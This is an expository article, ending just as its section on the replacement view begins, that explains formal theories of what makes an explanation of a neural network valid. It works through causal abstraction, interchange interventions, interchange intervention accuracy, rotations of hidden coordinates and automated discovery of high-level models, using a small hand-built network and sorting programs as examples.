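# Formal theories of explanation for AI systems: when an explanation is valid and how abstraction enters

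## What a theory of explanation for a neural network has to specify

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function gives good outputs on example data. Language models, image classifiers and game-playing programs are all neural networks. A theory of explanation for neural networks specifies when a simpler account of such a function correctly explains its behaviour.

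Researchers have worked out six main standards for explaining a neural network. Depending on the standard, an explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal values, describe each part accurately enough that the description can replace the part, match the network's own intermediate steps, shorten a mathematical proof about the network, or yield an estimate of its behaviour without running it. The sixth standard comes from logic and defines an explanation as a set of input features that guarantees a decision.

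Researchers need a theory of explanation for neural networks even though they can inspect everything inside one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and change any internal value at any time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a science of the mind with the same access to brains, and recall that many authors have thought good explanations would still be far off. Research on neural networks is roughly in that position. One could write an entire language model as one giant formula, as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, but the formula would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular situation.

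Guessing a network's method without looking inside it does not work well either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

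### Networks, causal models and interventions

The same difficulty arises in the network below, which is adapted from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard and is small enough to write out in full. It has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

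$$k_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),\quad k_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\quad k_3=h_1+h_2,\quad k_4=h_3+h_4$$

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4)$$

The multipliers (1, −1 and −0.99) are the weights. Each row of variables is a layer, each variable in it is a neuron, and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first layer takes the values 1, 0, 0, 0, the second takes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 0.01. These values are a complete and exact record of the run, but few people could tell from them what the network is for.

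The network outputs 0 when the inputs are equal within both the first pair and the second pair, or differ within both, and it outputs a number above 0 otherwise. We can describe this computation in three steps. Let $B_1$ be 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, let $B_2$ be the same for the last two, and let $C$ be 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$ and 0 if not. This three-step account is a high-level model, which is a simpler model proposed as the explanation. The low-level model is the network itself, described by its thirteen variables.

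Both are causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the other variables from them.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything that depends on it run as usual. When the three-step model receives the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the values in each pair differ, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 0 and $C$ is 1. Holding $B_2$ at 1 changes $C$ to 0, because the model then runs as if the second pair matched. The corresponding intervention on the network sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 0. On the same input, this moves the output from 0 to 0.01, from "same relation" to "different relation". The causal view bases its definition of a valid explanation, causal abstraction, on this kind of agreement between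 the model and the network.

Nobody writes out a large language model variable by variable, so researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they credit with a particular behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, mention a well-known circuit of interacting attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that lets a language model identify the indirect object of a clause.

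### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to describe any information-processing machine. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level describes how the machine physically carries out those steps.

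In the small network, "report whether two pairs show the same relation" is a computational description, and the three steps with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ are an algorithmic one. The sums and multiplications and the chip that carries them out belong to the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people already know essentially everything, formally, about neural networks at this lowest level.

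The explanations discussed here are mostly at the algorithmic level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw a comparison with cognitive science, where researchers can study the brain's biochemistry or only observable behaviour, but much of the interest is in the processes between the two. The logical view is an exception because it relates input features to decisions and can leave out the steps between them.

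"The algorithmic level" is a range of levels. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, which is a learning algorithm. Adam is a more specific version with its own schedule of updates, and a working implementation of Adam also needs details such as a learning rate. All three are correct answers to the question of which algorithm a computer is running.

### Same outputs, different steps

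Two programs that sort lists of numbers illustrate the next distinction. Bubble sort sweeps along the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a sweep needs no swaps. Merge sort splits the list, sorts each part in the same way, then merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) writes this recursive rule as $\mathrm{merge}(\mathrm{sort}(\text{first part}), \mathrm{sort}(\text{second part}))$.

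Bubble sort and merge sort both turn the list 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but they take different steps. Bubble sort produces 3, 2, 1, 4 after its first sweep, 2, 1, 3, 4 after its second, and 1, 2, 3, 4 after its third. Merge sort sorts the two halves into 3, 4 and 1, 2, then merges them. Because the two programs return the same output for every list, no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

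Intervening on the intermediate steps distinguishes merge sort from bubble sort. If we reverse the sorted half 3, 4 just before merge sort's final merge, the program incorrectly returns 1, 2, 4, 3, because the merge step relies on both halves being sorted. If we swap two items between sweeps of bubble sort, the later sweeps correct the order.

Suppose someone explains a merge-sort program by describing bubble sort. The explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness, meaning that it agrees with the program on outputs. But it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as agreement on the intermediate steps as well. This difference matters to someone who wants to modify the program or know what happens if part of it fails, but not to someone who only wants to predict the sorted list.

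Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the work on explaining language systems assumed, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The sorting programs show that the same predictions don't imply the same process. Tests of language models have the same problem. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 result in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. Small changes to the stories then made language models do much worse, which suggests that children and models had reached similar scores in different ways.

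Neither kind of faithfulness has much to do with how convincing an explanation is, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

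A claim that an explanation is faithful to an algorithm's steps needs to state the level of detail. Merge sort can handle the left part first or the right part first, and most programmers would call both versions the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that the ordinary notion of sameness does not seem to require a step-by-step match. The explanation "sort the parts, then merge" is faithful to both versions, but adding "left part first" makes it faithful to only one.

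### Four ideas from the philosophy of science

The classic philosophical account treats an explanation as a derivation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) require that a sentence describing the phenomenon follow logically from testable, true premises. These must include general laws that the derivation needs, and they usually include statements of particular conditions. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes room for the mercury; then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Laws of thermal expansion and facts about the tube entail both movements, so someone with the same premises beforehand could have predicted them. A long-standing difficulty is to say what a law is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories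 of Scientific Explanation* contrasts "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with the accidental truth that every member of a certain school board is bald. Neural networks add another difficulty, because derivations about them are so easy to get. The full record of a run is already a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, but it gives almost no insight. The proof view keeps the derivation and also requires it to be short.

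In James Woodward's account, to explain an outcome is to say how it would have differed if something else had been different. On this approach, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Ice cream sales and shark attacks both rise in hot weather, but closing the ice cream stalls would not reduce the attacks, so the sales do not cause them. The intervention needed to test a causal claim is often impossible or unethical in economics or medicine, but in a network it takes a line or two of code. This is a large part of why the causal and replacement views rely on Woodward's idea.

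Other philosophers think an explanation should describe a mechanism: the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. To explain why a metal rod lengthens when heated, they would say that its atoms vibrate more strongly and their average spacing grows, rather than cite the law that all metals expand when heated. In a neural network, the obvious parts may be the wrong ones to describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to correspond to meaningful functions. The internal-mechanism view combines this mechanistic account of explanation with the stronger claim that trained networks already contain explanations for researchers to extract.

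The fourth idea is that explanations compress. A table of a pendulum's position at every moment can be any length, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of it because the equation captures the regularity in the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, but they add that a zip file also compresses its contents without helping anyone understand them. Shortness therefore cannot be the only requirement, though it has the advantage of being measurable.

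### Five questions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recall two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with inconsistent mechanisms. A theory of explanation should provide a standard for settling such cases. For people to be able to apply it, that standard has to answer five questions.

1. What does the explanation explain? It could be one output on one input, or the way a network solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues trace these to different strands of research, and an answer to one is seldom an answer to the other. Part of the answer is the domain, the inputs and interventions for which the explanation is supposed to hold.

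2. In what terms? Candidates include single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activations, circuits, and the geometry of a whole population of neurons. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice as a hypothesis, partly because of evidence from brains: in the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read task information off the population after they exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. Anyone who looked only at selective neurons would have missed that.

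3. How do those terms map onto the network? In the small network, $B_2$ corresponds to the pair $h_3$ and $h_4$, and it has the value 1 when the two are equal. That assignment is an alignment, and without one the three-step account would say nothing about the network's insides. It is not enough that someone can read a quantity off the activations. Throw block letters into a pond, Millière and Buckner suggest, and a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of the word.

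4. How much error is acceptable, and where? Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will go wrong on some inputs, and they want degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and regions of input. Even the small network needs this. On inputs of 0 and 1 the three-step account is never wrong. Allow fractions, and on the input 1, 0, 1, 0.999 both pairs differ, yet the network's output is about 0.008, the answer for different relations. The tolerable amount of error also depends on purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model.

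5. What test could the explanation fail? Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings. A test has to be able to separate the proposed explanation from its rivals, and the most common experiment, removing a component and watching performance drop, often cannot. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Silencing one brain region for a moment stops the bird's song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers, so the first result had exaggerated what the region does. Networks have a similar problem, because later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head. A better test starts from the operation that the component supposedly performs and works out in advance which later values should change, in which direction, and which should stay as they were.

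## The causal view: an explanation must predict what interventions do

On the causal view, a high-level model explains a network if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. A precise definition must specify which interventions to consider and how to compare their effects in the network and the high-level model.

### From elections to neural networks

The definition comes from work on causality in general. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed it in 2017, under the name exact transformation, for cases where scientists describe one system at two levels of detail. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate it with an election in which 99 people vote on a proposition and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement and the total. The high-level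 model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the total with a variable for which side won.

Suppose the campaign runs the first advertisement. We can predict the group totals by working out the probabilities of all the individual votes and adding the votes up by group, or by running the advertisement in the group model directly. The group model is an exact transformation if both methods give the same probabilities for the group totals under every intervention on an agreed list. Here the list contains only the advertisements. It excludes forcing voter 3 to vote yes because nothing in the group model corresponds to that intervention.

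Beckers and Halpern thought this definition was too broad, for two reasons. One is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference. For example, a lamp might be on exactly when the position of a switch matches a hidden coin toss. If the coin is fair, the lamp is on half the time whatever anyone does to the switch, so a model in which the switch does nothing gives the right probabilities. If the coin is biased, the same model is wrong. They therefore defined uniform transformations, which have to work for every probability distribution over the background factors.

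Beckers and Halpern also objected that Rubenstein and colleagues let people choose the map between interventions separately from the map between states, which can hide differences in what each level allows. They derived the intervention map from the state map, then tightened the definition further. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups and assigns each group to one high-level variable. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and it is the one researchers have adapted to neural networks.

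A network's output is fixed once its inputs are, so Geiger and colleagues leave probabilities out. Their condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))=\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the low-level model (the network), $H$ is the high-level model, and $L_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$. $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the value of every variable after a run. The function $\tau$ converts a full set of network values into a full set of high-level values, and $\omega$ converts an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. To get the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and convert the result. To get the right side, we convert the intervention and run the high-level model under it. The two sides must be equal for every $i$ that $\omega$ covers.

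Both maps can be partial, meaning they may be undefined for some network states and interventions. Both must be surjective, so that every high-level state and every high-level intervention under consideration has at least one counterpart in the network. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order, so if one intervention fixes everything that another does and more, the same must hold of their high-level counterparts.

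### The small network, worked through

To apply the condition to the four-input network, one first needs an alignment. Formally, an alignment is a pair $\langle\Pi,\pi\rangle$. For each high-level variable $X$, $\Pi_X$ is the group of neurons that corresponds to it, and $\pi_X$ is a rule that converts the values of those neurons into a value of $X$. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. This is the alignment that Geiger, Harding and Icard use:

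| High-level variable | Neurons | Conversion rule |
|---|---|---|
| The four inputs | $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Unchanged |
| $B_1$ (first pair equal?) | $h_1$, $h_2$ | 1 if the two values are equal, 0 if not |
| $B_2$ (second pair equal?) | $h_3$, $h_4$ | 1 if the two values are equal, 0 if not |
| $C$ (same relation?) | $y$ | 1 if $y$ is 0, 0 if $y$ is above 0 |
| None | $k_1$ to $k_4$ | Ignored |

The alignment determines both maps. The map $\tau$ applies the rules to each group, and $\omega$ applies them to the values that an intervention sets, provided that it sets whole groups. In the election, fixing votes in a group has a high-level counterpart only if all 33 are fixed. If the condition holds with these maps, $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$.

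On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs are equal and the network outputs 0. To see what happens when the network represents the first pair as different, we run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. Then we run it on 1, 1, 0, 0 again while holding $h_1$ and $h_2$ at the recorded values. The second layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output is $1-0.99=0.01$. The conversion rules turn this into $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$ and $C=0$.

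In the high-level model, the matching intervention holds $B_1$ at 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0. The second pair is still equal, so $B_2$ is 1. Since $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ, $C$ is 0, and the two routes agree.

This operation is an interchange intervention, which researchers who work on language models often call activation patching. The input the network is running on is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement values is the source.

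One agreement proves little, but the network is simple enough to check completely. Write $p$ for the size of the difference within the first pair, $|x_1-x_2|$, and $q$ for that within the second. Then $h_1+h_2=p$ and $h_3+h_4=q$, and the whole network reduces to

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

On inputs of 0 and 1, $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1, even when they come from different inputs. The output is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they differ. The three-step model therefore matches the network on all 16 inputs and after every interchange intervention on $B_1$, on $B_2$ or on both. The minus sign before 0.99 is essential because with a plus sign, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the rule for $C$ would wrongly convert that to "different relations".

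Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for the same task, with three shapes as the possible objects. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources. Their code confirms that the three-step model passes on all of them.

The small network also shows why the conversion rules have to be partial. Suppose someone sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1. No input can produce this, since $x_1$ cannot be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. Since $h_1=h_2$, the rule in the table would give $B_1=1$, "the first pair is equal". But if the second pair is equal too, the network outputs 0.02, which means "different relations", while the high-level model gives the opposite answer. Leaving the rule undefined for values that no input produces, as Geiger and colleagues do in their own example, avoids this conflict because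 the explanation then does not cover those states.

### Where the match ends

The formula for $y$ also explains why the three-step model fails on some fractions. If $p$ is the larger difference, the formula becomes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01p-1.99q)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is more than 199 times $q$. A positive output is correct when $q$ is 0, because only one pair differs, but the network should output 0 when both pairs differ. If the first pair differs by 1000 and the second by 1, the network outputs $10-1.99=8.01$ instead of 0, so the three-step model is wrong about the network.

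So the explanation is exact on inputs of 0 and 1, and on whole numbers from 0 to 199, where no difference can be more than 199 times another. It fails once the range reaches 200. Raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 would move the limit from 199 to 1,999, but it would also shrink the output that signals "different relations" on binary inputs from 0.01 to 0.001. A weight of exactly 1 would remove the limit, but the network would then output 0 for every input. No weight of this kind makes the three-step model true of the network on all numbers, so the explanation always needs a stated domain.

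### Ignoring variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations. For the small network they go as follows.

1. Ignore variables. Dropping $k_1$ to $k_4$ and connecting the first layer directly to the output takes the network from thirteen variables to nine. The technical name is marginalization.
2. Merge variables. Treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and doing the same with $h_3$ and $h_4$, leaves seven.
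3. Merge values. On binary inputs each merged variable has three possible values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first becomes 1, for "equal", and the other two both become 0. The output 0 becomes 1 and the output 0.01 becomes 0.

In the remaining three-step model, only the third step turns numbers into answers to a question that a person might ask, and it is also the easiest step to get wrong.

A good merge can improve a causal explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. The bird then pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because it suggests the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Merging all the shades into "red" gives the right contrast, between red targets and targets of other colors.

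A bad merge discards a difference that the network uses, and one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples does this. The network computes the larger of two positive numbers as half the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $x_1+x_2$. They ignore the third term, merge the other two into one variable, and then merge its values until it records only whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The resulting model outputs $x_1$ if it is and $x_2$ otherwise, which is correct for every input.

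But it fails under an interchange intervention. With 1 and 2 as the base and 3 and 1 as the source, the merged variable takes the values 2 and 0 from the source, so the network outputs half of $2+0+3$, or 2.5. The high-level model outputs 1, the first number in the base, because its merged variable records only which number is larger, while the network also uses the size of the difference. The small network has the same weakness, but it does no harm on binary inputs because two different inputs always differ by 1.

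The three operations can also remove most of what there is to explain. Geiger and colleagues start from a causal model of bubble sort that includes every comparison and swap. Ignoring the comparisons leaves a model with the state of the list after each sweep. Merging all the sweeps, and then merging each resulting history into its final value, leaves a model that maps unsorted lists to sorted ones. This model is a legitimate abstraction of bubble sort, but it is equally one of merge sort, so someone who wants to know which program is running has to stop abstracting earlier.

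### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks are too large to check completely, and proposed explanations of them are rarely exact. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big)=\mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big]$$

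$P$ is the probability distribution from which the experimenter draws interventions, $\mathrm{out}$ selects the output variable, and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. IIA is one of many ways to grade an approximate abstraction. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

When the base and source inputs differ, IIA can distinguish explanations that agree on every output. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the two pairs show the same relation exactly when the number of 1s is even, so pairing the inputs differently gives the same answers. A rival model could compare $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$, then check whether the two comparisons match.

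Suppose we align the rival's first comparison with $h_1$ and $h_2$, and use 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 0 as the source. In both, $x_1$ equals $x_3$, so the rival predicts that swapping in the source's values will not change the output, but the network's output goes from 0 to 0.01. Over all combinations of base and source, the rival matches the network exactly half the time, which is chance level. The original three-step model matches it every time.

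The rival fails whichever hidden neurons we choose. Every hidden neuron has the value 0 on both the input 1, 1, 1, 1 and the input 0, 0, 1, 1. But the rival's first comparison holds for one of these inputs and not the other, so no rule could recover its result from the hidden neurons.

An IIA score also depends on $P$, even when the network and the explanation stay the same. Suppose the experimenter draws every input at random from 0, 1 and 1000, and takes the first pair's hidden values from the source. The intervention will sometimes combine a difference of 1 with a difference of 999 or 1000, and the original three-step model will fail in those cases. Its IIA is then 65/81, or about 80%. If the inputs are only 0 and 1, or only 0 and 1000, its IIA is 100%.

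### Translations: when the variables are not the neurons

Someone designed the small network so that each step has its own neurons, but gradient descent does not usually produce such networks. Researchers have known since the 1980s that trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on the two-pairs task could not find any groups of hidden neurons that served as $B_1$ and $B_2$.

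The information may still be there in different coordinates. Geiger and colleagues give a network that outputs 1 if its two binary inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs, but turned through 20 degrees:

$$y_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ+x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad y_2=-x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The output step reverses the turn, adds up the two recovered inputs and checks whether the sum is 2.

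We can test whether $y_1$ carries $x_1$ with an interchange intervention on $y_1$ alone. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of about 0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 0) gives about 0.94 and −0.34. With the source's first hidden value and the base's second, the output step computes a sum of about 1.77, and the network outputs 0 because the sum is not 2. If $y_1$ had carried $x_1$, the intervention would have combined a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base, and the network would have output 1.

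Suppose we turn the hidden values back before swapping. The base becomes 0, 1 again and the source becomes 1, 0. Swapping in the source's first coordinate changes the base to 1, 1. Turning this forward again gives about 1.28 and 0.60, and the network gives the correct output, 1, when the hidden neurons hold these values. A reversible change of variables like this turn is called a translation, and swapping values in the new coordinates is called a distributed interchange intervention.

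An intervention of this kind replaces part of what each neuron stores, rather than setting the neuron to a constant, and lets the network compute the rest as usual. The new mechanism therefore depends on the old one. Geiger and colleagues call such operations interventionals. To keep interventionals from being arbitrary, they require them to obey two laws that ordinary interventions obey. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. "Set the tens digit to 7" obeys both laws, so we can treat the digits of a number as separate variables even in a machine that stores only whole numbers. "Flip this bit" breaks the second law, because flipping the bit twice restores it, while the second flip alone would change it.

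Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so distributed alignment search finds one by training. The researcher picks a high-level model, a layer, and the number of coordinates to give each high-level variable. The method then uses a trial rotation to run distributed interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement while the network's weights stay fixed. On the trained two-pairs network, rotating a hidden layer was enough to make the three-step model fit.

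This is better evidence than reading a variable from the activations, because the rotated coordinates have to control the output. But the search optimises for agreement with the hypothesis under test. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that the search may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs it used, and that more powerful search methods increase the risk of overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps, changing variables and then grouping them, into a single definition. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of permitted translations, such as all rotations or all reversible functions. Then $H$ is an abstraction-under-translation of $L$ relative to $\mathcal{C}$ if $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $t(L)$ for some $t$ in $\mathcal{C}$. They propose this as an account of what it means for any system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm.

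The choice of $\mathcal{C}$ can decide whether a circuit counts as implementing a model, as one of their examples shows. The example is a circuit for the two-pairs task with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair is equal, and nothing uses it. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. A reversible change of variables turns this circuit into the three-step model, although the two look very different. The change keeps $D_1$ and replaces $D_2$ with a new variable that is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. The new variable is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, so it behaves just like $B_2$. The change is reversible because $D_1$ and the new variable together determine $D_2$.

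This translation requires odd interventions. To set $B_1$ to 0, one has to fix $D_1$ at 0 and replace the mechanism of $D_2$ so that it outputs 1 when the last two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Setting $D_1$ alone does not change the output. Many people would say that such a circuit does not really compute whether the second pair is equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the translation gives full control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A distinction like this is hard to avoid, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no limit on $\mathcal{C}$ and under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

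### A theory of questions and answers

By 2026, researchers had defined exact, uniform, strong, constructive, interchange and distributed abstractions, but had not agreed on when to use each. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) put most of them into one form using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine.

They start from queries, the questions that one can put to a model. "What is the output, given the inputs and a value for $B_1$?" is a query. An abstraction pairs each high-level query $Q_H$ with at least one low-level query $Q_L$, and supplies conversions $\tau$ between the two levels such that

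$$\tau\circ Q_L=Q_H\circ\tau$$

The symbol $\circ$ means "after". Answering a query in the network and then converting the answer must give the same result as converting the inputs and then answering in the high-level model. Category theorists call a family of conversions that satisfies this for every query a natural transformation. Kinds of abstraction differ mainly in the queries they cover. Constructive abstraction covers interventions that set variables to any value. Interchange abstraction is weaker and covers only the values that some input produces.

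High-level and low-level queries can be matched in two directions. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level query and leaves the values to be filled in later, so "fix $B_1$ at some value" becomes "fix $h_1$ and $h_2$ at some values". An upward abstraction maps interventions with specific values from the low level to the high level. It goes in this direction because several low-level interventions can have the same high-level counterpart. In the small network, setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ amounts to setting $B_1$ to 0. Most authors state their definitions in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental and show how to derive the upward form from it.

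They also prove that if $H$ is an abstraction of an intermediate model, and that model is an abstraction of the network, then $H$ is an abstraction of the network. This result allows a rotation followed by a grouping of variables to count as one abstraction.

Lorenz and Tull's main addition is a stricter standard, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires queries about the whole model to have matching answers. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to a particular part of the low-level model and to match that part on its own. The small network meets this standard on binary inputs, if we count only hidden values that some input produces. The connections from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $h_1$ and $h_2$ implement $B_1$, those from $x_3$ and $x_4$ to $h_3$ and $h_4$ implement $B_2$, and everything from the first layer to the output implements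 $C$. They work out which groupings of variables allow mechanism-level abstraction, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet the standard and do not test it on a trained network.

### Finding a high-level model without proposing one

Everything so far assumes that someone already has a high-level model to test. People can propose one for a network that adds two-digit numbers because they know how to add, but they may not know what to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from the low-level variables alone.

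Their method looks for bottlenecks in the wiring. Suppose many variables influence many others, but only by way of a few hidden quantities, which they call factors. Written as a table of which variable influences which, the wiring then has a simple structure. If there are $n$ variables and $m$ factors, the $n$-by-$n$ table $A$ splits into two much narrower ones:

$$A=Q\diamond R^{\top}$$

$Q$ records which variables feed into each factor, and $R$ records which variables each factor feeds. The symbol $\diamond$ stands for a matrix product with yes-or-no entries, so one variable influences another if at least one factor connects them.

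The small network has this structure. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ feed the neurons $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$, which depend on them only through their sum $h_1+h_2$, the size of the difference within the first pair. This sum is one factor, and the corresponding sum for the second pair, which feeds $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_4$, is another. These factors are close to $B_1$ and $B_2$, but they are sizes rather than yes-or-no answers, so someone would still have to merge their values to get the three-step model.

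Saulus and colleagues prove that if factors of this kind generate the low-level variables, a causal model of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, in Beckers and Halpern's sense. To show that the factors can also be recovered, they assume that each factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that is fed only by that factor. In the small network, $h_1$ and $k_3$ are anchors for the first pair's factor. With anchors, the table can be split into $m$ factors in only one way, apart from their order. A neuron can still belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction forbids.

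The values of the factors are harder to identify than how they are connected. Any reversible relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well, as long as the mechanisms that use the factor change to match. If the factors depend linearly on their input variables, only their scale and offset remain undetermined.

In simulations with known true factors, where the theory predicts recovery up to scale and shift, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because mixtures of the true factors also correlate well with the originals. In one of the better settings, the learned factors scored 0.93, compared with 0.69 for a random rotation of the true factors. In one of the worst, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68.

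Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to classify numbers below one million as divisible by 6 or not, and looked for three factors in each network's 96 hidden neurons. A person would probably check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The factors matched such concepts with an average score of 0.72 on a measure of dependence that allows for non-linear relations, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. Most of the success came from divisibility by 2, which had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with one factor. On the non-linear measure, divisibility by 6 scored 0.55 and divisibility by 3 only 0.32. The low score for 3 could mean that the method missed a step or that the networks use some shortcut that works up to a million, and these measurements are not enough to determine which.

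An interchange intervention on the learned factors would help decide, but Saulus and colleagues leave experiments on steering a network through its factors for future work. They also assume that the researcher knows the number of factors in advance, which is unlikely for a network that nobody understands yet.

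## The replacement view: each part can be swapped for what the explanation says it does

On the replacement view, an explanation of a network is valid if replacing a part of the network with the explanation's version of that part leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. This test compares the original network with a hybrid of the network and the high-level model, whereas the causal view's test compares the network with the high-level model run separately.

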